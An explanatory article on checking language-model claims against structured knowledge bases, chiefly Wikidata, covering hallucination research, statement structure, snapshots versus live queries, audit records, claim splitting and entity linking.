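# Using Structured Knowledge Bases to Check What Language Models Say

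## What a knowledge base is and how it can check a language model

A knowledge base is a collection of facts in a fixed form that software can read. The largest open one, Wikidata, belongs to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that also hosts Wikipedia, and anyone can read or edit it. Wikidata stores a fact such as Marie Curie's birthplace as a separate record instead of within a paragraph, as a Wikipedia article does, so a program can retrieve the value, the source an editor cited for it and its edit history. This makes Wikidata a possible check on language models, the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A checker breaks a model's answer into single claims, looks each one up and reports whether it agrees with the stored facts, conflicts with them or remains unresolved.

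### Why fluent answers can be false

Language models produce false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. These plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different wrong title, and none gave the correct year.

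Part of their explanation is statistical. They imagine a pool in which half the entries are valid statements and half are random errors, and they sort it by the model's own probabilities: any statement to which the model assigns more than a set probability counts as valid. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the pool that the sorting gets wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. As a rule of thumb, then, a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it missorts statements. No pattern in the training text reveals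 a stranger's birthday, so the sorting fails for birthdays. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once in that text, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach models to decline such questions. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

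In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, on a scale that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals. Its hallucination rate was 11 percent, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly, and partial answers or none to the rest. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Gemini got about 59 of every 100 questions right and about 5 wrong. That is a low error rate for hard questions, but a reader cannot tell from the model's prose which answers are wrong.

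A cheap way to check a language model's answers is to have a second model judge them, but this fails when both models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both chose a wrong option, they chose the same one about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason.

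Hiring judges from several companies helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The judges were 91 to 93 percent accurate, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The authors convert this into an effective number of judges,

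n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where n is the actual number and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 carry the information of about 1.4 independent ones. The task was to compare responses, not to look up facts, so the figure for factual claims may differ. The panel was useful all the same: its majority vote was right in 93 percent of the pairs. But its agreement is weak evidence on exactly the questions that models tend to get wrong, and Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors against a small set of trusted examples. A knowledge base offers a much larger outside record, and its mistakes come mostly from editors and import scripts.

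### The parts of a Wikidata statement

In its simplest form, a fact in Wikidata is a triple of a subject, a property and a value, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). The subject is usually an item, which is an entry for a person, place, work or idea. Items have identifiers that begin with Q, and properties have identifiers that begin with P. In an example from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, "Douglas Adams is a human" becomes Q42 P31 Q5. The identifiers distinguish items that share a name. For example, the singer (Q303) and an album (Q610926) are both labeled "Elvis Presley".

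A bare triple can leave out something essential, so Wikidata's full unit, the statement, has room for more. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, use the marriage of the actors George C. Scott and Colleen Dewhurst, which lasted from 1960 until their divorce in 1965. Laid out in parts, with an invented source, the statement looks like this:

| Part | In this example | Purpose |
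|---|---|---|
| Item | George C. Scott | The subject of the statement |
| Property | spouse (P26) | The relation |
| Value | Colleen Dewhurst | Another item; elsewhere a date, number or text |
| Qualifiers | start 1960, end 1965 | Details that narrow the statement |
| Source | stated in: a biography | The document behind the statement |
| Rank | normal | The editors' preference among competing values |

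Suppose a model claims that Scott and Dewhurst were husband and wife in 1966. The claim matches the triple but conflicts with the end date. Falquet and Aljalbout found qualifiers on about 20 percent of statements. IBM's German website, for example, is the company's official site only for Germany, so dropping that qualifier changes the meaning. Some qualifiers matter less to a check. *Filling in the Blanks*, a 2025 review of Wikidata's content gaps, repeats an example from Wikidata's help pages in which a qualifier on Emma Watson's entry in the Harry Potter cast list names her role, Hermione Granger. The statement that Watson is in the cast is still true without it.

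Sources are also property-value pairs. The property is usually "stated in" for a publication or "reference URL" for a website. According to Wikidata's help page *Help:Sources*, most statements should have a citable source, so some may have none.

Each Wikidata statement has a rank, which helps distinguish between competing values. Editors mark a statement as preferred when it is the most current or best reflects consensus, and as deprecated when they know it to be wrong; all other statements stay normal. According to Wikidata's help page on ranks, Barack Obama's two children both have normal rank because neither value is more correct than the other. *WiDiff* (2026), a study of Wikidata's edit history, points out that ranks and qualifiers let Wikidata keep outdated facts alongside current ones. A check that ignores ranks and qualifiers may therefore confirm a claim with an outdated or even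 a deprecated statement.

Editors can also enter "no value" or "unknown value", two special cases in Wikidata's glossary. "No value" under "spouse" means the person never married, whereas a missing spouse statement means only that nobody has added one.

*SQuIREL* (2026), a framework for measuring how richly Wikidata describes its items, explains that Wikidata can express the same fact as a direct triple or through a full statement. A query for the direct triple is simpler, but it doesn't return qualifiers or sources.

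### Wikidata's size, editors and history

In October 2026 Wikidata held more than 123 million entries, over 120 million of them items. Falquet and Aljalbout counted 1.62 billion statements at the start of 2025. That total is a poor measure of how well Wikidata covers the facts people ask chatbots about. By the same count, about 30 percent of statements record who wrote a work or which other works it cites. About 831,000, or one in every 2,000, use the property "spouse."

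Wikidata has over 24,000 volunteers, according to *Wikidata & Wikibase*, an account by Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops the software. Some edit by hand. Others upload whole tables with tools such as OpenRefine or run bots, which need the community's approval, according to *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025). *Talking Wikidata* (2024) counted 399 bots, about 100 of them active in any month. Farda-Sarbas (2024), in a Berlin dissertation, reports that the community relies on bots for most edits. Much of the data used to check a language model has thus come in bulk from other databases, and possibly no person has ever looked at the particular statement used in a check.

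Wikidata took over the role of an earlier knowledge base, Freebase, which Metaweb opened to the public in 2007 and Google later acquired. By January 2014 Freebase held about 2.4 billion facts on 44 million topics. That December Google announced that it would shut Freebase down and help move the data to Wikidata, and the site went offline in May 2016. Wikidata had begun in October 2012 as a store of links between Wikipedia's language editions. It added statements in February 2013 and a public query service in September 2015.

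### The check in five steps

Computational fact-checking over graphs of this kind began around 2015, when researchers started scoring a claim by how closely a graph connected its subject to its object. Those claims were already triples, whereas a language model writes prose, so checking its answers takes more work. An example is the answer "Marie Curie, a physicist born in Paris, was fond of cycling".

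1. **Extract claims.** The checker splits the answer into atomic claims, each of which can be true or false by itself. Here there are three: Curie's occupation, her birthplace and her fondness for cycling.
2. **Link entities.** The checker matches each name to an item and each relation to a property. "Paris" should lead to the French capital and not to Paris, Texas.
3. **Query.** The checker asks the knowledge base for the stored values, usually in SPARQL, the query language of Wikidata's public service.
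4. **Compare.** "Physicist" is among the stored occupations, so the stored facts support that claim. The stored birthplace is Warsaw, which contradicts Paris. If no statement bears on cycling, that claim stays undecided.
5. **Record.** The checker saves the claim, the query, the statements it found and the verdict, together with the date of the data, so that someone else can repeat the check.

Language models often do part of this work themselves. *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations* (Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes one system, KGR, that uses a language model for every stage, from extracting the claims to correcting the answer. The researchers doubt that pipelines built entirely on prompts will be robust, and they ask developers to report the error rate of each stage. Their doubt is reasonable, since a model that misreads a sentence will look up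 the wrong thing. Still, the model's job here is to translate a sentence into a query, which a person can compare with the original, and the fact itself comes from the knowledge base rather than the model.

Developers can also use a knowledge base to supply facts before the model answers. Some add triples to the training data, but more commonly they retrieve relevant facts and put them in the prompt with the question. To support retrieval, Wikimedia Deutschland released a database in 2025 that lets AI applications search about 23 million Wikidata items by meaning. Supplying facts can prevent errors instead of catching them afterward. But Lavrinovics and colleagues note that developers have little control over how a model uses the text in its prompt, and that the supplied evidence may conflict with what the model learned in training. Developers therefore still have to check the finished answer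 to know whether it reflects the supplied facts.

Using the same knowledge base to supply facts in the prompt and to check the output makes the check less independent. If the prompt includes a wrong Wikidata statement and the model repeats it, a checker that consults Wikidata will miss the error. The model can also repeat such an error when the prompt includes nothing from Wikidata, because technology companies have trained AI systems on Wikidata for years.

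A checker could search the web instead. FLEEK, another system that Lavrinovics and colleagues discuss, can verify claims against either a knowledge graph or a search engine. Web text covers far more subjects, but a search returns passages, and a person or model must still read them and decide whether they support the claim. A structured lookup returns a value, so the checker can test directly whether, for example, the stored birthplace is the item for Warsaw. The terms for describing a lookup's results have to account for its narrower coverage.

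### Verdicts and measures

The examples for the last three terms below all concern the same imaginary set of 100 atomic claims, 20 of them false.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The stored facts agree with the claim | "Curie was a physicist" |
| Contradicted | The stored facts rule the claim out | "Curie came from Paris by birth" |
| Undecided | The stored facts do not settle the claim | "Curie was fond of cycling" |
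| Open-world assumption | A fact missing from the knowledge base may still be true | No spouse statement does not mean unmarried |
| Coverage | The share of claims that the knowledge base can settle either way | It settles 40 of 100: 40 percent |
| Precision | The share of "contradicted" verdicts that fall on false claims | 8 of 10 such verdicts: 80 percent |
| Recall | The share of all false claims that the check marks as contradicted | 8 of 20 false claims: 40 percent |

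The open-world assumption makes the undecided verdict necessary. Wikidata is incomplete, so a checker that treated every missing fact as a contradiction would reject many true claims. An airline, by contrast, can treat a passenger missing from its list as having no seat, because the list is complete by design.

Coverage also limits recall. If the knowledge base has nothing on half of the false claims, a check that follows the open-world assumption can catch at most half of them, however well it links and compares. Experiments that draw all their test claims from facts already in the knowledge base remove this limit, so a method will show higher recall in them than on a chatbot's ordinary answers.

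## Choosing a knowledge base and making each check repeatable

The choice of knowledge base largely fixes a check's coverage, and it also affects how easily someone else can retrace a verdict.

### Which collection suits which claim

Wikidata is the natural default for claims about people, places, works and organizations. It covers a very broad range of subjects, and its editors can record a death or an election result within minutes. Its CC0 licence waives copyright, so a company can build the data into a product without asking permission or giving credit.

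DBpedia, which started in 2007, extracts facts from Wikipedia articles, mainly from infoboxes, the summary boxes beside the text. It is most useful with datasets that already label their entities with DBpedia identifiers. YAGO, an academic project, takes most of its facts from Wikidata, sorts them into a simpler set of classes and drops facts that break its rules, such as a birthplace that is not a place. This makes its data cleaner but reduces its coverage somewhat. Wikidata, DBpedia and YAGO all draw on the work of Wikimedia's volunteers, and one editor's mistake can end up in all three, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

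Checking medical claims requires a more specialized knowledge base. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, merges more than a hundred medical vocabularies and links their different names for the same disease or drug. A checker can use it to recognize that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. UMLS also stores relations, such as which drug may treat which disease, but much of it concerns naming and classification, and it is a poor guide to doses or outcomes. Other medical graphs exist, and FAITH's developers tested their checking method with several.

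For figures such as unemployment or life expectancy, a checker can use Google's Data Commons, which combines statistics from sources including the US Census Bureau and the World Bank. The checker has to match the place, date and definition as well as the number, because two agencies can publish different unemployment rates for the same month and both be correct.

Chatbots also repeat rumors that professional fact-checkers have already examined. *ClaimsKG*, a database from the German social science institute GESIS, lists 74,066 claims from 13 fact-checking websites, including PolitiFact and Snopes. For most claims it gives the wording, the author, the verdict and a link to the fact-checker's review, though not the review's text. It has 43,371 false claims and only 8,935 true ones, presumably because fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful. A match gives the checker a person's reasoned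 judgment, but the lack of a match doesn't show whether a claim is true. The latest release ends in January 2023, so it doesn't cover newer rumors.

The newest candidate is *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, February 2026), which links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to 3.01 billion places in Wikipedia articles across 316 language editions. It suits a checker that has to show readers a passage as well as a database entry.

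| Knowledge base | Subjects | Path back to a source | Updates | Licence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | General | Sources on most statements; public edit history | Continuous | Any use (CC0) | Volunteer editors |
| DBpedia | General | Wikipedia article | Periodic releases | Reuse with credit, on the same terms | DBpedia Association and volunteers |
| YAGO | General | Wikidata item | Occasional new versions | Reuse with credit | Academic researchers |
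| UMLS | Medicine | Original vocabulary | Twice a year | Free registration; some vocabularies add limits | US National Library of Medicine |
| Data Commons | Statistics | Original dataset | Varies by provider | Varies by provider | Google |
| ClaimsKG | Claims that fact-checkers have reviewed | Link to the review | Latest data from January 2023 | Noncommercial research only | GESIS |
| FactNet | Wikidata's facts, with Wikipedia passages | Exact place in a dated article | Fixed at November 1, 2025 | CC0 for data; credit and same terms for text | Shen and colleagues |

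### How FactNet ties facts to passages

FactNet's software takes a statement, opens the subject's article in each language edition and looks for the stored value. It ranks links to the value's own article highest, such as a link to "Warsaw" in the article on Marie Curie, followed by infobox fields and then matching dates, numbers or text. For each match, it saves the article's page and revision numbers and the position of the passage. The process has no random steps, so the same input files, software versions and settings give the same output. When Shen and colleagues tried to find one million of the saved passages again, 99.63 percent were exactly at the recorded position.

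A passage can contain the value FactNet is looking for without expressing the fact. Based on human review of 4,200 matches, the researchers estimate that 92.1 percent are correct. Accuracy ranges from 80.8 percent for the weakest type of match to 97.3 percent for matches through links. The software also misses about 24 percent of the facts it should find, and dates and family relations are among those it misses most often. The main cause is paraphrase. For example, "she died the following spring" contains no date to match. The lack of a passage in FactNet is therefore no reason to doubt a statement.

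Some Wikipedia infoboxes take their values from Wikidata, so an infobox that agrees with Wikidata may only be a copy of it. Shen and colleagues recommend using sentences alone, without infoboxes and tables, where independence matters. In a test where software labeled claims as supported, refuted or lacking evidence, this restriction lowered accuracy from 70.1 to 66.2 percent. For an audit, the loss seems worth accepting, although a human-written sentence may still rest on the same outside source as the Wikidata statement.

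FactNet's range of languages may matter more than its size. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about 2,000 of its facts. It answered wrongly 22.4 percent of the time in English and 44.1 percent in the languages with the least data. Current models probably do better in both cases, but an English-only check would miss errors in the languages where they were most common. FactNet's own coverage is also thinner in those languages. It misses 17 percent of facts in the best-covered languages and 36 percent in the least covered.

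### Live data or a snapshot

A checker can query Wikidata live or use a snapshot. Live data is more current. If a prime minister resigned this morning, a checker using last month's snapshot will mark an outdated claim as supported and a correct one as contradicted. But checks against live data are hard to repeat. If a checker marks a claim as supported on Monday and an editor changes the value on Tuesday, a reviewer who runs the same query on Wednesday will get "contradicted". Neither made a mistake, but they can't settle who was right without a record of Monday's data.

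Researchers tend to choose repeatability. In *Wikidata Search Traces*, Langlais (2026) built multi-step questions for AI agents on a frozen copy of Wikidata and checked that each had exactly one answer. An edit to live data could add a second answer at any time. FactNet's test questions also come from a frozen copy, so they don't depend on any outside service.

How recent the data must be depends on the claim being checked. One contributor to Wikimedia Phabricator, the task tracker for Wikimedia's software, suggested that most users of the query service do not need real-time data. The contributor had not measured this, but it is plausible for language models, whose answers mostly concern facts that change slowly or never. A month-old snapshot works as well as today's data for checking a birthplace. Officeholders, sports records and company ownership can change within a month, so checking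 them requires more recent data.

A checker can take its verdict from a snapshot and query the live data only for properties that change often. If the two values differ, it should store both, along with the date of the edit, instead of silently using the newer one. The snapshot's delay also gives editors time to undo vandalism before a checker uses the vandalized data.

Snapshots also have drawbacks. The full FactNet dataset takes up 894 gigabytes, although a version with the 50 largest languages and the strongest evidence takes up only about 120. Wikimedia publishes complete copies of Wikidata (dumps) but does not keep every old one. Anyone whose checker relies on a dump should therefore archive it with a checksum, a short code computed from the file that reveals any later change.

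### Wikidata's access routes

The Wikidata Query Service, which accepts SPARQL, has been under strain for years. It runs on Blazegraph, a database program that nobody has maintained since 2018. According to Wikidata's *New Database Back End for WDQS*, a proposal from May 2026, the service had about one incident a week serious enough to count against its reliability targets.

To reduce the load, the Wikimedia Foundation split the query data in May 2025, moving scholarly articles to a separate service. *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports that these articles account for more than half of Wikidata's triples. An engineer switched off the old combined service on January 20, 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The split affects only queries, so editors still work on a single Wikidata.

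The split doesn't affect most checks. According to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*, queries that don't need scholarly articles work as before, and the rest must combine results from both services. To check "the author of this paper was born in Warsaw", a checker needs the paper from one service and the author's birthplace from the other. If it queries only the main service, it will find no paper and return "undecided" even though Wikidata has the answer. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, considers two-part queries too difficult in practice. Bluerasberry works on Scholia, a research-browsing tool that the split disrupted, and so has a stake in the matter. The Scholia team now uses an undivided copy of Wikidata at the University of Freiburg.

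That copy runs on QLever, an open-source database program from the same university. In June 2026 the Foundation and Wikimedia Deutschland chose QLever to replace Blazegraph, and they aim to move all queries to it by June 30, 2027. In their tests, QLever loaded all of Wikidata and matched or beat Blazegraph on every target measure, though on a limited set of queries. Some doubt remains about how it will perform under the full load of users and edits.

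The move could also break queries saved in old audit records. Blazegraph accepts a customized form of SPARQL, and the Scholia team had to modify about 400 queries to run them on QLever. To keep its queries working in 2028, a checker should write them in standard SPARQL 1.1 now and record which program ran them.

A checker that already knows an item's identifier can request the item directly, without SPARQL. Wikimedia Enterprise offers a trial version of a service that returns an item's latest revision. It also offers a trial version of a paid stream that delivers every edit along with the full item. An organization could use the stream to keep its own dated copies, which would be useful because the company does not yet sell Wikidata snapshots. Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) announced an increase in the free allowance for direct requests from 5,000 to 50,000 a month, which is still small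 compared with the output of a popular chatbot.

A checker can find the identifier with the Wikidata Embedding Project, Wikimedia Deutschland's search by meaning, which opened to the public in October 2025. Wikidata's *Vector Database* explains that the project turns each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that entries with related meanings have similar vectors. The search also turns a plain-language question into a vector and returns the nearest entries. Language models can connect to the search through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for giving models access to outside tools.

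The project covers at most about a quarter of Wikidata, based on the figure of 30 million entries in The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025). The search can also return the wrong entry. There is always a nearest match, so a search for an obscure chemist may return a better-known one with a similar career. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) describes using vector search to find candidate items, then fetching their exact labels and connected facts directly from Wikidata. A checker should likewise use the plain-language search to find candidates and base its verdict on the stored statements.

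### What "auditable" requires

A check is auditable if an outsider can see the statement behind the verdict, find its source, learn who changed the statement and when, and rerun the query with the same result. Wikidata meets these requirements unevenly.

Anyone can look up a statement, since every item has a public page and every statement has its own identifier. But Shen and colleagues found at least one source on only 72 percent of statements. For the rest, an outsider can see the value but not where it came from. Some sources name only the Wikipedia edition from which a bot copied the value, so an outsider still has to find out where Wikipedia got it.

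Wikidata's public edit history shows when each change was made and by which account, though the account may be pseudonymous or a bot. The history covers the whole item, so finding the edit that set a person's birthplace can mean going through many unrelated changes. UMLS and Data Commons identify the vocabulary or dataset an entry came from but offer no comparable public history.

Whether an outsider can rerun the query depends on how much data it used. For a fact on a single item, a revision number is usually enough, because Wikidata keeps old versions of its pages and anyone can open the one the checker used. A query that combines facts from thousands of items has no single revision number, so the outsider would need a snapshot of the data and would have to load it into a program such as QLever, which can hold all of Wikidata on one large server. A university or a regulator could realistically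 do this, but most readers could not.

### The audit record

The record below is for the earlier example, the claim that Marie Curie was born in Paris. The identifiers for Curie, the two cities and the property are real, but the source, dates and edit details are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Full answer | "Marie Curie, a physicist born in Paris, was fond of cycling" |
| Atomic claim | Marie Curie's place of birth is Paris |
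| Entity links | Marie Curie: Q7186; place of birth: P19; Paris: Q90 |
| Snapshot | Wikidata dump of November 2, 2026, with checksum |
| Query | `SELECT ?s ?place WHERE { wd:Q7186 p:P19 ?s . ?s ps:P19 ?place }` |
| Query program | QLever, with version number |
| Raw result | One row; reply complete |
| Statement | Identifier; Warsaw (Q270); normal rank; no qualifiers |
| Source | Stated in: a biography, page 12 |
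| Last change | Revision 2090000001, by ExampleBot, March 3, 2024 |
| Comparison rule | A person has one birthplace; Warsaw is not in Paris |
| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Language models | Name, version, prompt, settings and output for each step |
| Date of check | November 20, 2026 |

The query returns the place given in every birthplace statement on Curie's item, along with the statement's identifier, which the checker can use to look up the rank, qualifiers and source. Qualifiers may be more common than in Falquet and Aljalbout's count, since Shen and colleagues found them on 36 percent of statements.

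Saving the raw result of each query lets a reviewer tell a failed query from a missing fact. On a discussion page at Wikidata (2026), a developer reported that a few times a week the query service sent a reply that a program could not read, possibly because it was cut short. A checker that does not detect this fault might treat the reply as an empty result and return "undecided".

Showing the query to readers is useful even without the rest of the record. In *Introducing Quagga Agent*, Romanello and Singh (2026) present an AI agent that answers questions from knowledge graphs in the social sciences and humanities and gives the exact query with each answer. They call the answers "verified", which slightly overstates their reliability, because a query can run without errors and still retrieve the wrong information. For example, a search for Curie's places of residence would return Paris and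 seem to confirm the false birthplace. Someone who knows SPARQL can spot that mistake in seconds by reading the query, but couldn't spot it from the answer alone.

### What logging can do about opaque models

A reviewer can inspect everything in the record from the query to the source, but often can't inspect the steps before and after, because language models perform them. In DataTalks.Club's *How to Reduce LLM Hallucinations with Wikidata*, a workshop by Philippe Saadé of Wikimedia Deutschland, participants built a checker with three stages. A search by meaning finds candidate statements, a language model ranks them, and another model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. A reviewer can see each stage's inputs and outputs, but not why the ranking model ranked one statement above another.

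If the checker saves the output of each stage, a reviewer can keep the extracted claims fixed and rerun the query and comparison to see whether an error arose in the model or in the lookup, although the log can't show how the model works internally. The log should include the candidates that the model rejected, since the right item may be among them. It should also include the full original answer. If the model misses a false claim during extraction, the checker never looks it up or gives a verdict on it, so a reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the extracted claims with the original text.

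Logs also let people estimate error rates by checking only a sample. Shen and colleagues needed only 4,200 human judgments to estimate the precision of three billion FactNet matches to within about one percentage point. A team could sample its checker's extracted claims and entity links in the same way. It should draw separate samples for different languages and kinds of claim, because a step can fail badly on one language or kind of claim even when the overall average is good.

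Repeating the model's own steps is harder. A model's output may vary even with the same prompt and settings, and a company can withdraw an old version. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, which avoids the second problem. Open-weight models need not be less accurate at this work. When Langlais gave two models the same tools for searching Wikidata, the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B answered 74 of 100 questions correctly and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna answered 61. The test was small and measured search rather than claim checking, but it suggests that a checker can archive its language model alongside its snapshot without losing much accuracy.

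## Turning a model's answer into database queries

Before a checker can query Wikidata, it has to turn the model's prose into atomic claims, items and properties. In an invented example, a model answers, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 and kept radium by her bed." The year is wrong. According to *Marie Curie*, a page on the Nobel Prize website, she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911.

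### Splitting the answer into claims

The sentence makes three claims:

1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911.
3. Marie Curie kept radium by her bed.

Splitting the second claim, "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911", any further would hide its error, because "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" are both true. But if the checker treated her birthplace and the prize as a single claim, a wrong year would make a correct birthplace count as wrong too.

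*EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a system for handling conflicting evidence, has a workable rule for splitting an answer into claims. It instructs a language model to separate joined parts if one could be supported and the other not, to keep dates, quantities, negations and time limits, and to add no facts. The ban on adding facts matters because a capable model has probably learned when Curie won the physics prize and may silently change an answer's 1911 to 1903 as it rewrites the claim. The checker would then confirm something the answer never said. The instruction to drop hedges is less convincing, because "Curie may have kept radium by her bed" is a weaker claim than "Curie kept radium by her bed".

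Each claim also has to make sense by itself. The Curie sentence names her only once, so the checker must add her name to the other two claims. If the next sentence were "She shared it with her husband", the checker would have to replace both "she" and "it". Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noted in *GraphEval* that checkers working sentence by sentence can lose track of whom "he" refers to. They had a model convert the whole text into triples with a single prompt.

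More recent evidence favors resolving such references in a separate step. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared models' lists of claims for 635 sentences with lists written by people. The best method had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite each sentence to stand alone before splitting it into claims. It scored 81.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Asking the model to resolve references internally while splitting gave worse results.

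Some sentences should produce no claims. For example, "Suppose Curie had stayed in Warsaw" doesn't assert that she stayed. *DecMetrics* (2025), a method for scoring how well claims are split, warns that a checker that treats everything as verifiable will also extract examples and hypotheticals.

Dates and conditions are hard to fit into plain triples. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, an older system, produces separate triples for the population, the year and the exclusion. The subject of the last two is "France's population of 64.5 million", and a checker is unlikely to find a Wikidata item for that. TriQua instead creates one triple for the population and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers, much as Wikidata does. About 44 percent of the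 facts it extracted from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT needed at least one qualifier.

Liu and colleagues also tested the systems on 200 longer GPT-4 answers about subjects such as business and virology. Two language models, used as judges, found that 98 to 99 percent of TriQua's claims followed from the original text, compared with 91 to 93 percent of RefChecker's. A third system, VeriScore, which writes claims as full sentences, did best at making claims that could be understood on their own. It succeeded for 97 to 98 percent of claims, compared with TriQua's 94 to 95 percent, but it sometimes added context that was not in the text. These verdicts are only a rough guide, because the judges agreed only moderately on which qualifiers TriQua had misused. For a database check, the qualifier format still seems the best choice, because the checker can compare a year in the claim directly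 with a year in the database statement.

TriQua's relations are free text, such as "has population of". A checker that uses it still has to find the matching items and properties.

### Linking names to items

The name "Marie Curie" is easy to link to its Wikidata item, Q7186, and a second catalog can confirm the match. Carnegie Hall Data Lab's *Marie Curie*, an entry in the New York concert hall's open data, links to the same item and gives the same birth date as the Nobel Prize website, November 7, 1867. The birth date is a better check than her occupation, which the entry lists as "speaker", presumably because she once spoke at the hall.

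"Elvis Presley" is harder because the singer and the album share that label, which Wikidata allows as long as their descriptions differ. Suppose a model writes "Elvis Presley came out in March 1956". A linker that always chooses the more famous item will look for a release date on the singer's item, find none and leave the claim undecided. A checker can instead list every item with a matching name and discard those that don't fit the property. Here "came out" suggests the property "publication date", which applies to works and not people, so the checker can rule out the singer. When a claim fits both items, as "Elvis Presley was a sensation in 1956" does, the checker should record both candidates.

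Two people with the same name are a more dangerous case, because both items will have birth dates, birthplaces and occupations. If the checker picks the wrong person, it may find a conflicting value and reject a true claim. Other details in the answer can often help it choose. For example, if the answer calls the person a physicist and gives a birth year, the checker can compare both details with each candidate before it looks at the claim in question. It should not use the disputed detail to choose, because it will then tend to pick whichever person fits the claim.

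*Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that matches names to identifiers in two steps. It first searches Wikidata for the exact keywords. If that fails, it converts the name to a vector and takes the identifier with the closest meaning. The agent finds properties the same way.

Trying keywords first makes sense, since an exact match takes little compute and a reviewer can easily retrace it. The vector search can help when the wording differs, as with "the King of Rock and Roll". But an exact search for "Elvis Presley" returns two items, so the vector search never runs and the checker still has to choose between them. Ma and colleagues also give their agent a tool that returns an item's label, description and aliases, which it needs to make that choice. On test triples from Wikidata,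 this definition tool accounted for 34.5 percent of the agent's tool calls. Linking still caused errors. The agent got 63 triples wrong in one set of 1,000, and the researchers attributed 14 of those to aliases, identifiers and similar problems with entities.

A linker also needs to be able to return no match. Leaving a name unlinked reduces coverage somewhat, but a wrong link can produce a wrong verdict that a real Wikidata statement appears to support. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses ReFinED, a dedicated linking program, with a second program as a fallback. If neither finds an item, the system skips the name and may search the web instead.

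The value in a claim must also be linked to a Wikidata item. In the Curie example, "Warsaw" is Q270 and "Nobel Prize in Physics" is Q38104. Linking the prize to Q7191, the general item for the Nobel Prize, would be a mistake because Wikidata normally records the particular prize. WDQS Tutorial's *Exercise*, part of a course on Wikidata's query service, notes that the individual prizes are subclasses of Q7191. To check the looser claim that Curie won "a Nobel Prize", the checker has to search for any award in that class.

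### Mapping the wording to a property

Similar wording can require different properties. "Born in Warsaw" requires "place of birth" (P19), and "born in 1867" requires "date of birth" (P569). "Won" requires "award received" (P166) and "was up for" requires "nominated for" (P1411), so a checker that confuses the two will treat nominees as winners. "Came from Warsaw" could refer to a birthplace, a former home or the last stop on a journey. When the wording is vague, the checker should try each plausible property and log which ones it tried.

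Wikidata's numeric identifiers make mistakes hard to spot. *Automating SPARQL Query Translations between DBpedia and Wikidata* (2025) contrasts them with DBpedia's readable ones, such as "birthPlace". If a model writes P20 (place of death) instead of P19 (place of birth), the query still runs. A checker testing the claim that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw would then compare Warsaw with the place in France where she died and wrongly reject the claim.

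A language model should never write identifiers from memory. *MetaboT* (2025) notes that a model may fail to recall an identifier correctly even if it appeared in the training data. The system, which queries chemistry data, looks identifiers up first and gives them to the model along with a description of how the database links its entries. Models don't always use such help, however. In *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) gave models tools for searching Wikidata and other knowledge graphs, but the models often skipped the property search and invented properties, even after their queries had failed. Walter and Bast had some early success with a safeguard that returns an error message if a query contains an identifier that no earlier search found. A checker can enforce the same rule without a language model.

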